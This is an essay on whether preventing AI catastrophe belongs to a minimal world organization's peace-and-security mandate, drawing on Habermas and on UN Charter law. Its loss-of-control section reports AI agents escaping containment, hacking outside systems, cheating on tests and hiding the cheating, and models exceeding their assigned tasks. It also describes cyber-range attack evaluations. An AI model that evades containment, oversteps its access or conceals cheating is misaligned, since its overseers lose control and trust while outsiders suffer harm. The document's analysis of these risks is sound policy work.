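# Does preventing AI catastrophe belong to a minimal world organization's peace-and-security mandate?

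## What is a minimal world organization, and why are its powers limited?

A minimal world organization is a global body whose only powers are to secure peace and basic human rights. It cannot expand its own remit. The idea comes from political philosophy, and its best-known defender was the German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas.

People fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, which here means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or major war. Such harm would cross borders, so a global body looks like a natural candidate for preventing it. It is much less obvious whether a minimal world organization may take on the job, since it has so few powers.

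The United Nations (UN) is the closest existing equivalent to such a body. Fifty-one states founded it in 1945, at the end of the Second World War, and it now has 193 members. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, which can debate almost anything but mostly issues recommendations. The Security Council has fifteen members, and the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, gives it the main responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and any one of them can veto a decision. The Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

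The Council's peace-and-security mandate is its authority to prevent and respond to threats to international peace. This mandate has unusual legal weight because Council decisions can bind every member state. According to Giegerich, in *The Is and the Ought of International Constitutionalism*, lawyers widely agree that these decisions also override members' obligations to each other under other treaties. The many specialized agencies that work alongside the Assembly and the Council, in health, telecommunications and other fields, have no such authority.

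### Kant's league and Kant's world republic

Habermas built his design on a problem posed by Immanuel Kant. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant asked how states could escape a condition in which any of them may go to war whenever it chooses, and he considered two solutions. One was a world republic, which would put all nations under a single constitution and enforceable law. War between states would then disappear, because any remaining fighting would be a matter for police and courts. The other was a league of nations, a voluntary association whose members renounce aggression and submit their disputes to arbitration but stay sovereign and can leave.

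Kant thought reason called for a world republic, but he settled for a league of states as a "negative surrogate" because states did not want to give up their sovereignty. He also feared that a single state covering the whole earth would become a "soulless despotism" and erase the differences between peoples.

In *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society?*, Habermas (2005) argues that Kant overlooked a third possibility, mainly because of two assumptions. First, Kant had the French republic in mind, where sovereignty was indivisible, so he assumed that a people must either keep its own state or dissolve into a larger one. The United States had already shown that a federation can divide sovereignty between levels of government. Second, he assumed that a constitution always founds a state. An older, liberal kind of constitution only limits powers that already exist, as when nobles,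 clergy and towns restrained a king. Such a constitution could hold states to a common law without a world government.

Kreide, in *Preventing Military Humanitarian Intervention?*, describes the result as a path between the world republic and a treaty that its parties may walk away from. (She compares Habermas with the American philosopher John Rawls, who also began from Kant but built his theory on agreement among peoples.)

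### Three levels

The design has three levels. Habermas describes it most fully in *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?*, a chapter first published in German in 2004, the year after the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's approval.

Habermas places a single actor, a reformed UN, at the top, on what he calls the supranational level. Its two functions are securing peace and protecting human rights. He insists that it perform them "non-selectively", meaning that it may not act on one massacre and ignore the next. He also wants to detach this core from the surrounding specialized agencies.

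A minimal world organization lacks a power that every ordinary state has, the authority to decide how far its own authority reaches. German lawyers call this *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. A parliament that decides railways or gene editing now need regulating can, within its constitution, start regulating them. In a longer, undated manuscript of his 2005 essay *A political constitution for the pluralist world society?*, Habermas writes that the UN "lacks the competence to define or expand its own competences at will". States give the UN its powers through treaties, and on this view they would have to grant any new ones the same way.

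Habermas calls the middle level transnational. At this level, the major powers would negotiate in permanent conferences over what he calls global domestic politics, meaning worldwide questions of fair distribution, in areas such as energy or finance, that require compromise. The negotiating powers have to be few, and each has to be strong enough to carry out an agreement across a large territory. Most countries are too small for that, so Habermas wanted them to form continental unions modeled on the European Union. In 2005 he thought that only the United States was ready for this role. These powers would continue to compete much as they do now, but none could treat war as a legitimate way to settle a dispute.

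The third level consists of the states, which keep the armies and the police. The world organization decides when force is lawful, and willing members lend it the means to enforce its decisions. Saramago (2019), in *Jürgen Habermas and the Democratization of World Politics*, points out that this reverses the history of the state, in which rulers first gained a monopoly of force and law constrained it later. Between countries, the law comes first and is difficult to enforce.

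Habermas's evidence that this can work is the European Union, whose members carry out European law although Brussels has no troops to make them. In an interview, *Discourse Theory and International Law* (von Bogdandy and Habermas 2013), he hoped that the decisions of a reformed Council might some day draw the same voluntary support "as a matter of routine". The comparison is a stretch, because the EU's members are neighbouring democracies with a common market to lose, while the UN is open to every state. Habermas concedes that no such routine support yet exists for the world organization's decisions.

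By 2013 he thought of the international community as made up of citizens as well as states, so he added a world parliament, which he called indispensable. He gave it "relevant but rather limited competences", which it would share with the member states.

### Why the powers stop at peace and rights

Habermas opposes giving a world organization broader powers, although many people would like it to do more. His reason is legitimacy, which is roughly whatever makes a decision deserve acceptance from the people it binds.

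A democratic state draws its legitimacy from elections, parliamentary debate, a press that can criticize the government, and the ability of a new majority to repeal bad laws. It also relies on citizens feeling enough solidarity with one another to accept decisions that go against them. A taxpayer in Munich, for example, pays for a school in Rostock and accepts this because the people there are fellow citizens.

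Very little of this reaches the world organization. Governments create it by treaty, and their consent gives it some legitimacy, but the more it governs, the less their consent to an old treaty can justify its decisions. This would be true even if every member were a democracy because, as Habermas explained in the interview, each electorate authorizes only its own government, while the joint decision affects everyone. The people subject to that decision feel it as the intrusion of a foreign power.

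Habermas did not think a world government answerable to world elections was possible or, given Kant's worry about despotism, desirable. He asked instead which tasks a world organization could perform with the modest legitimacy it can get.

Habermas argues that peace and basic rights require only that people around the world react alike to the worst things that governments and armed groups do. They do not have to share "thick political value-orientations", the common assumptions that unite the citizens of one country. People who disagree about God, markets and the family can still be appalled by the same massacre or unprovoked invasion. He argues that this shared outrage is enough to hold together a community as abstract as "world citizens".

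Outrage fades and the media can steer it, so Habermas ties it to a firmer foundation, negative duties. These are duties to refrain from a wrong rather than to provide a good. He names two, the duty not to wage wars of aggression and the duty not to commit crimes against humanity. He holds that every culture has these duties at its root, and he calls this common basis "slender but robust". International courts and the world organization also use these duties to justify what they do. So when the organization condemns an invasion, it appeals to a rule that the watching public already accepts, and no worldwide vote was needed to establish it.

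Deciding whether an army has crossed a border, or whether a government is killing part of its own population, largely means applying a rule to facts, which courts know how to do. But no existing rule settles how much of the cost of cleaner energy India should bear and how much Germany should, and any answer will favour somebody. In the 2005 essay, Habermas says that the world organization's business has become more legal than political, and that it therefore needs less democratic backing. He openly assumes, for the sake of argument, a Council that acts impartially under the scrutiny of the International Criminal Court. The actual Council falls short of that, and Habermas himself saw the law of the stronger in its veto.

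The same reasoning rules out the larger agenda. Agreeing that mass murder is wrong does not settle how to design a trade regime, and Habermas finds the negative duties "an overly slender basis" for decisions about distribution, such as those involved in the work of the World Trade Organization, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Policies that redistribute wealth within a country need the consent of voters, however imperfectly they give it, and voters have no way to give that consent to policies made between countries.

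In a later book, *The Crisis of the European Union* (2012), he gave another reason. The answers to economic, social and ecological questions depend on ideas of the good life, which differ between cultures, whereas everyone shares the wish to be spared violence. A world body that decided how people should farm or heat their homes would be imposing some peoples' way of life on the rest.

The argument explains why the list should contain these two functions and not two others, which a cruder case for small government does not. But it depends heavily on the claim that all cultures share the negative duties, and Habermas asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Even people who share these duties can disagree about particular cases. Habermas correctly says that the interventions in Kosovo and Iraq drew a critical response around the world, but people divided sharply over both.

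Giegerich thinks Habermas underestimates how intrusive the organization's other function, protecting human rights, can be. If the rights are numerous and detailed, enforcing them leaves national governments with few political choices. He notes that Britain and Poland obtained opt-outs from the European Union's charter of rights. His objection seems right, and it means the organization stays minimal only if the "basic human rights" it protects are a short list.

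### Three kinds of problem

Under this argument, the world organization may do some things and not others. In the 2005 essay, Habermas sorts the remaining problems further, and his examples matter a good deal for AI.

He assigns peace and human rights to the world organization, which can act against a state's will. He calls a second group of problems "technical". Governments coordinate on these by exchanging information, consulting, training each other's officials, agreeing on rules and checking that everyone keeps them. His examples are standard measures, the regulation of telecommunications, disaster prevention, the containment of epidemics and the fight against organized crime. The third group, the "political" questions of global domestic politics, includes energy, the environment, finance and the economy, which all raise the question of who gets what.

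Habermas treats a problem as "technical" rather than "political" when solving it does not threaten interests rooted deep in the structure of national societies. Stopping an epidemic is technical in this sense because everyone wants it, while raising the oil price is political because some people don't. Technical problems can still be difficult. In the longer manuscript, Habermas grants that coordination problems also involve conflicting interests and that their details "can be fatally complex".

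The line also doesn't depend on how many people might die. An epidemic can kill more people than a war. The manuscript cites the High-level Panel, which UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed to propose reforms. In its December 2004 report, the Panel observed that the influenza pandemic at the end of the First World War killed some 100 million people in little more than a year, far more than the fighting had, and concluded that the idea of security should widen. Habermas discusses that conclusion with some sympathy, but he still classes epidemics as technical matters, alongside telecommunications.

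In the manuscript, Habermas also lists problems the world organization should not have to handle, including the gap between rich and poor, the ecological balance and the containment of "collective risks". He says these belong to global domestic politics because nobody can solve them by using law and military force against unwilling or incapable states. So "disaster prevention" is technical and "collective risks" are political, but he does not explain how to tell them apart. The difference is easy to see for earthquakes and exchange rates, but not for a new technology that might accidentally kill a great many people.

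### Where AI catastrophe would go

The 2005 essay does not mention AI, and its categories give conflicting answers when one tries to apply them.

If a small group used an AI system to design a pathogen and then released it, this would be mass killing, which violates one of the clearest negative duties and would cause worldwide outrage. Described that way, the attack belongs with peace and human rights. But it would also cause an epidemic that has to be contained, and the attackers may be a criminal network. Habermas puts both epidemics and organized crime on the technical list.

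Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their overseers' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them, is a harder case still. It may involve no aggressor and no intent to harm. In that respect it resembles a disaster, which again points to technical coordination, such as shared warnings, common tests and exchanges between engineers. But serious prevention might require limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Somebody would have to decide who may build these systems, how large they may be and who shares in the profits. Such limits would burden some countries far more than others and extend into energy and economic policy, which would make the problem political by Habermas's own test.

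A third case is AI that unsettles relations between armed states, for instance by helping one find the submarines that another relies on for its nuclear deterrent. This could cause a major war, so peace is directly at stake. But a state that builds a better detector has attacked nobody and broken neither of the two negative duties, and it would probably describe its work as self-defence.

In all three cases, people would readily condemn the catastrophe, or at least mourn it, once it happened. Prevention has to start earlier, when there is a laboratory or a data centre and a disputed estimate of risk, but no crime to provoke outrage. Habermas's "slender but robust" consensus is strongest after a catastrophe has happened. His texts leave open how far it supports measures against a harm that has not occurred and that some governments think unlikely.

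Whether preventing AI catastrophe belongs to a minimal world organization's peace-and-security mandate affects how governments would pursue it. If it does belong, the Security Council could order states to act and enforce the order with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. If it is a technical matter, governments would coordinate through an agency, and success would depend on their willingness to cooperate. If it is a matter of global domestic politics, the major powers would have to negotiate an agreement, and any of them could hold out for better terms.

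Reading the peace-and-security mandate too narrowly would leave the prevention of mass death to goodwill, while reading it too widely would give a body with weak democratic credentials a say over the leading technology of the age and, through it, over how whole economies develop. The limit on the organization's powers was meant to prevent it from making that kind of decision. The Council cannot resolve the difficulty by declaring AI its business, because a minimal world organization has no power to extend its own powers. Unless preventing AI catastrophe already falls within the task of keeping the peace, properly understood, states would have to add it by treaty.

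## Which AI dangers could count as security matters?

Some AI dangers resemble threats the Security Council already handles, while others are more like industrial accidents. There is a good case for including a danger in the peace-and-security mandate if it could start a war or kill on a large scale, and if it crosses borders, so that no government can deal with it alone. The case is stronger if the danger would involve someone committing a wrong, because the negative duties in Habermas's argument forbid wrongs and don't cover bad luck. Governments that distrust each other would also need evidence that they could all accept.

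The three dangers researchers raise most often are loss of control, the destabilization of relations between armed states, and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical or large cyber attacks. Lists vary a little. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), the computer scientist included misuse and loss of control, but the other danger he listed was the concentration of power.

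### Biological and chemical attacks

To carry out a biological attack, an attacker has to obtain a dangerous organism, grow it, keep it alive and spread it. Written instructions are not enough for this, because the work also takes practical skills that people usually learn in a laboratory from someone who already has them. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. It did more harm with the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

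The fear is that AI could supply the skills such a group lacks. A general-purpose model can explain a method, work out why an experiment failed and suggest what to try next. This help would mostly benefit beginners. Specialized models trained on biological data are more likely to help experts, for instance by proposing proteins that do not exist in nature.

In either case a person would be using AI to commit mass murder, so it is clear who would be to blame. A contagious pathogen would also spread across borders, wherever the attacker lived. Victims of a chemical weapon do not infect anyone else, so even a horrific chemical attack could affect only one country, although the attacker might have used a model from another.

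Testing this danger directly would mean carrying out an attack, so researchers use substitutes, such as exam questions, written laboratory plans and harmless experiments that require similar skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, and its tests cover chemistry and biology as well as hacking.

Some of the newest work examines whether safeguards last. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. One safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well and selectively for protein models, but might not last if someone trained the model further. AISI also tested whether coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original is much less useful.

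The companies are still adjusting what they look for. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its latest assessment of the dangers its own systems pose, *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a revised threshold for models that could help develop novel biological and chemical weapons.

This evidence is a reason to take the danger seriously, especially since one of the better safeguards for open models may be removable. It doesn't show that a beginner with a chatbot could cause a pandemic. A model may give excellent advice to someone who still can't keep a cell culture alive, and the substitutes researchers use make it hard to tell how often that would happen.

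### Large cyber attacks

AI makes hacking cheaper and reduces the skill it requires. A cyber attack would count as an AI catastrophe only if it killed people on a large scale, for example by cutting off power, water or hospital care for a long time, or if it led to a major war. The attacker could be a criminal group, a terrorist or a government.

Hackers can reach any country with an internet connection, but most attacks have victims in only one country. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites figures from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024. Of these, 322, or about 3 percent, affected more than one member state. Even so, a victim's government may be unable to stop an attacker who lives abroad.

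Researchers can test hacking far more directly than biology, because they can build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and let a model attack it. One of AISI's earlier ranges, *The Last Ones*, imitated a small, weakly defended company network, and a complete attack on it took 32 steps. According to AISI, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts, while the next best model averaged 16.

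AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI had deliberately left a route for attackers in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models had to find a way in and exploit it without human help.

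OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

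The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the results do not describe the versions the public uses, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No defenders monitored the network or responded to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The range also imitated a company's computers, and breaking into those falls short of blacking out a country.

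An outside test of GPT-6 Astra had more mixed results. In one set of challenges described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, for instance, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with it.

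A company's safeguards help only while the company controls the model. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute warned that open models might not match the more recent jumps as quickly. If they do keep pace, people who have no agreement with OpenAI and can remove any safeguard will have abilities like those in the Zero Energy test sometime in 2027. No single government could then prevent misuse by regulating the companies on its own territory.

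Researchers have measured AI capability for this danger better than for any other in this section. They know much less about how many people an attack could kill, because that depends on how quickly defenders, who can use the same models, repair their systems.

### Loss of control

Loss of control can happen without an attacker. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers train them partly by rewarding good results, and an agent can learn to get the reward in ways they never intended, such as cheating on a test. This is a nuisance while the agent is weak and confined, but it becomes dangerous if the agent can reach outside systems, hide what it is doing and keep going when people try to stop it. It could lead to catastrophe only if the agent did all of this well enough to defeat human efforts to regain control.

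The developer might be careless, but nobody would intend the harm. Borders would offer little protection, since an agent that can break into computers can do so anywhere.

A milder version of this happened in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the incident in a September brief, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarizes. OpenAI has said that Astra, then still in preparation, was not involved.

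Bengio's speech to the Council seems to refer to the same episode. He said that agents escaped their containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating. If that is right, the agents broke into another company's systems to get better test results rather than to gain power.

On September 23, the day the Council discussed frontier AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The incident bears on the question of borders because an American company's software had entered another state's systems. A week later, the US Senate held a hearing on "rogue AI". In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, discussed the Hugging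 Face attack and patterns of risk across the industry.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four cases look more like accidents caused by poor containment than like agents escaping their overseers.

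Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more worrying case. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The cyber safeguards were off, as is usual in such tests, but nobody had told the model to attack outsiders.

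AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted one kind of unauthorized attack more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so more capable models do not always behave better.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their overseers' intentions and that people can no longer stop them. The events of 2026 clearly meet the first condition, but they do not show that people had lost the ability to stop the agents, and a catastrophe would depend on that.

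### How sure can anyone be about loss of control?

In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour at odds with what people intended. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that people would probably catch much of any resulting harm. The report also lists weak points in this argument, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks.

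METR checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for this review. Their best guess was that the risk in July had been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards.

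The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Any reassurance that depends on the models' limits could soon be out of date, because models are becoming more capable every few months.

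Other experts also describe the science as immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A company can report that a model did well on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has taught the model to behave well or only to pass the tests.

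The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026), which the General Assembly set up in 2025, published a preliminary report in July. The panel may inform policy but not recommend it. According to the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin, Bengio, its co-chair, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. His statement fits the evidence well, since nobody can reliably say whether the chance of disaster over the next few years is tiny or substantial.

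### Relations between armed states

AI could also contribute to a war between countries that both want to avoid one. The gravest case is nuclear war, where officers may have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack is real. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

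A military could use AI to sort sensor data, estimate what an enemy is planning or suggest responses, without letting it launch anything. Even then, the system could give a confident but wrong warning, and tired people with little time could defer to it. Two rival systems might also react to each other faster than commanders can follow. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge does not cover the software that shapes what a president believes when making the decision.

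A race for decisive advantage could be dangerous even if every weapon worked as intended. Decisive advantage means a lead so large that rivals could no longer defend themselves. A government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival will soon gain such a lead has a reason to act first, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's data centres.

The fear would be more reasonable if AI sped up AI research, because the leader could then use its systems to extend its lead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

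Outsiders cannot fully check this. In its accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that even people who had seen this evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. A rival government would know still less about how fast a foreign company was moving, and might well assume the worst.

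Rivalry between states is already affecting AI policy. The World Internet Conference complains that some countries use export controls and "technological blockades" to gain a strategic advantage, and that this leaves less room for cooperation. American officials would describe the same controls as protection against a military rival. The United States and China have nevertheless reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents.

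Such an agreement could help, because an escaped agent and an enemy operation may look alike at first. The Australian case involved two allies. If an American company's agent had entered a Chinese government database during a crisis over Taiwan, officials in Beijing might have taken it for espionage or preparation for an attack. They would have had to decide whether to believe Washington's explanation.

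A war between states caused by AI is the most obvious fit for the peace-and-security mandate, since preventing such wars is the Council's original purpose. It crosses borders by definition. Blame is harder to assign, because each government can honestly claim that it is protecting itself. The evidence that AI would cause such a war is also weaker than the evidence for the other dangers. Militaries keep their systems secret, and nobody can repeat a nuclear crisis to measure how often it ends in war. The case therefore depends on past false alarms and on reasoning about incentives. I would not dismiss such reasoning, but it gives no basis for estimating a probability.

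### The case for doubt

Some experts expect AI to spread slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a "normal technology". In their view, an invention changes the world only after people have turned it into products and reorganized their work around it, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. If AI follows this pattern, governments and companies will have time to find problems and adapt, and a world organization has less reason to take emergency measures.

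The argument is strongest where AI has to work inside large, cautious institutions. An army will probably not give a new model an important role in nuclear command the month it comes out. The argument also applies to biological attacks, since an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

The sceptics' argument about slow adoption applies less well to hacking, because a criminal doesn't need permission or a redesigned factory to use a new model. Between April and November 2026, the best result in AISI's tests went from 3 successes in 10 on a weakly defended network to success in every run on a well-protected one. Slow adoption elsewhere would not have prevented the July incident, which happened inside an AI company, where the newest systems are in use before anybody else has them.

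Other sceptics distrust the people giving the warnings, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and strict safety rules can favour large firms that can afford to comply. Bengio acknowledged in his speech that many people suspect a "marketing stunt", but replied that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

The independence of those experts is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. This argument has some merit. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, although it removed nothing from it, and it did remove important evidence from the November study. But METR's criticism of the risk report suggests some independence from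 the company, and AISI belongs to a government, even if it depends on companies for voluntary access to their models.

A company may gain commercially from saying that AI in general is dangerous, but it also gains from saying that its own current models are safe. Anyone who discounts the warnings because of this interest should discount the reassurances too.

These doubts affect the dangers differently. A reader who ignored everything the companies publish about themselves would still have AISI's hacking results and know that agents had entered a foreign government's systems. That reader would have much less evidence about how far AI helps with biological weapons, or whether AI research is accelerating enough to alarm a rival state. The worry about nuclear command would hardly change, because it never depended on the companies' claims.

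## Can AI risk be a "threat to the peace" in law?

Before the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, it must find a "threat to the peace", unless a war or an attack has already begun. The UN Charter does not define the phrase or list the dangers it covers. How broadly the phrase can be interpreted largely determines whether the peace-and-security mandate already includes preventing AI catastrophe or states would have to add it by treaty.

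Lawyers generally treat the UN Charter as technology-neutral because its rules concern the effects of an act, not the tools behind it, so it hardly matters that nobody in 1945 was thinking about AI. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, covers this point. The International Court of Justice took the same view of the Charter in 1996, when it held that the rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

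### From investigation to force

Under Article 24, UN members give the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The article also requires the Council to respect the UN's purposes and principles, and refers to later chapters for the Council's specific powers.

The mildest of these powers is investigation. Article 34 allows the Council to look into any dispute, or any situation that might cause friction between countries, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace if it continues. This threshold is low enough that an AI agent's intrusion into a rival government's database could justify an inquiry. At this stage, though, the Council can generally only recommend a settlement.

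Article 39 opens Chapter VII of the Charter, which contains the Council's binding powers. The Council must first find that a state has committed aggression, or that something has breached or threatens the peace. It can then make recommendations or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications. If the Council thinks these are inadequate, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, point out that the Charter's plan for members to supply the Council with troops was never put into practice, so the Council authorizes willing states to use force instead.

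An Article 39 finding matters so much because of two other articles. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 2(7) forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, and most governments would put licensing a data centre in that category. The ban does not cover enforcement measures under Chapter VII, however. A government could therefore not lawfully reject sanctions over its AI companies as interference in its domestic affairs, although it could reject a recommendation on those grounds.

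### How much freedom the Council has

The drafters of the Charter deliberately left the Council wide freedom to judge when to step in. The best-known judicial account of that freedom comes from the war crimes case against Duško Tadić, the first defendant before the tribunal that the Council created for the former Yugoslavia in 1993. Tadić argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal and that states should have done so by treaty or by amending the Charter.

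In October 1995, the appeals judges of the International Tribunal rejected his argument. They thought a court could fairly readily identify an act of aggression, but they called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept". The Council therefore has very wide discretion, though the law still requires its findings to stay within the UN's purposes and principles.

The judges also explained how the meaning of "threat to the peace" can broaden. In 1945 many people would have considered a civil war a country's own affair. But the Council later treated fighting inside the Congo, Liberia and Somalia as threats to the peace, sometimes at the General Assembly's urging, and the judges concluded from this practice that UN members now shared the wider understanding. If the Council made findings about AI over many years and members went along with them, a later court could reason in the same way.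 This precedent is awkward for a minimal world organization, which cannot enlarge its own powers, although the judges did rely on the agreement of the membership at large.

They interpreted the Council's choice of measures just as broadly. In their view, the examples in Article 41 are "merely illustrative", and the article requires only that a measure not involve force. If the Council can create a criminal court under that article, it could presumably also order states to report large AI training runs or admit inspectors to data centres.

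The limits are weaker in practice than they sound. The judges in Tadić's case did not have to decide how far "threat to the peace" extends, because a war was already under way and he had stopped disputing that point. They examined the Council's decision only to decide whether they could try him. The International Court of Justice says it has no general power to review the decisions of UN bodies, though it will consider objections to them when a case requires it. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must treat a Council resolution as valid unless the Court takes up the matter. A badly mistaken finding about AI could therefore bind 193 countries for years.

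The Council's members have sometimes been more restrained than the law requires. On January 31, 1992, they met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. Their joint statement, the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), described "non-military sources of instability" in economic, social, humanitarian and ecological matters as threats to peace and security. By itself, that description would bring almost any serious problem before the Council, but the leaders immediately added that the UN membership as a whole should deal with these matters, "working through the appropriate bodies".

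The leaders treated weapons of mass destruction differently. They also called the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace, but they committed the Council's own members to preventing the spread of the relevant technology. Calling something a threat therefore did not automatically make it the Council's job. By this distinction, AI that throws millions of people out of work would go to other UN bodies, while AI that helps people make biological weapons would go to the Council. The statement was not an Article 39 finding and did not bind anyone, but it is good evidence of how the major powers understood the mandate at a time when they were unusually willing to cooperate.

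### A precedent without a culprit

On April 28, 2004, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which created binding law on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is the closest precedent for a resolution on AI because it deals with a general danger and does not accuse any particular country or group.

The fear was that terrorists would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. RFE/RL reported that Pakistan had recently admitted that the father of its nuclear programme was involved in a network selling nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. Most arms treaties had focused on what states did, leaving gaps that private traffickers could use.

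The resolution requires every state to do three things:

- It must not support non-state actors that try to acquire or use these weapons.
- It must pass and enforce laws against such activities, including laws against financing them or helping with them.
- It must keep track of the weapons and related materials, guard them, and control its borders and exports.

States also had to send a first report within six months to a new committee made up of the Council's members.

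Some of the definitions matter for AI. A non-state actor is a person or organization "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that this can include an ordinary company, such as one that ships chemical weapons without a government's permission. "Related materials" include technology that could be used to design or make the weapons, if national control lists or relevant international arrangements cover it.

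The Council justified all this by finding that the spread of these weapons is itself a threat to international peace. In the debate a week earlier (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, 2004), supporters argued that the danger was urgent, that the law had a gap, and that negotiating a treaty might take years. The French ambassador, Jean-Marc de La Sablière, said that the Council was only setting goals and that each state would choose its own penalties and regulations.

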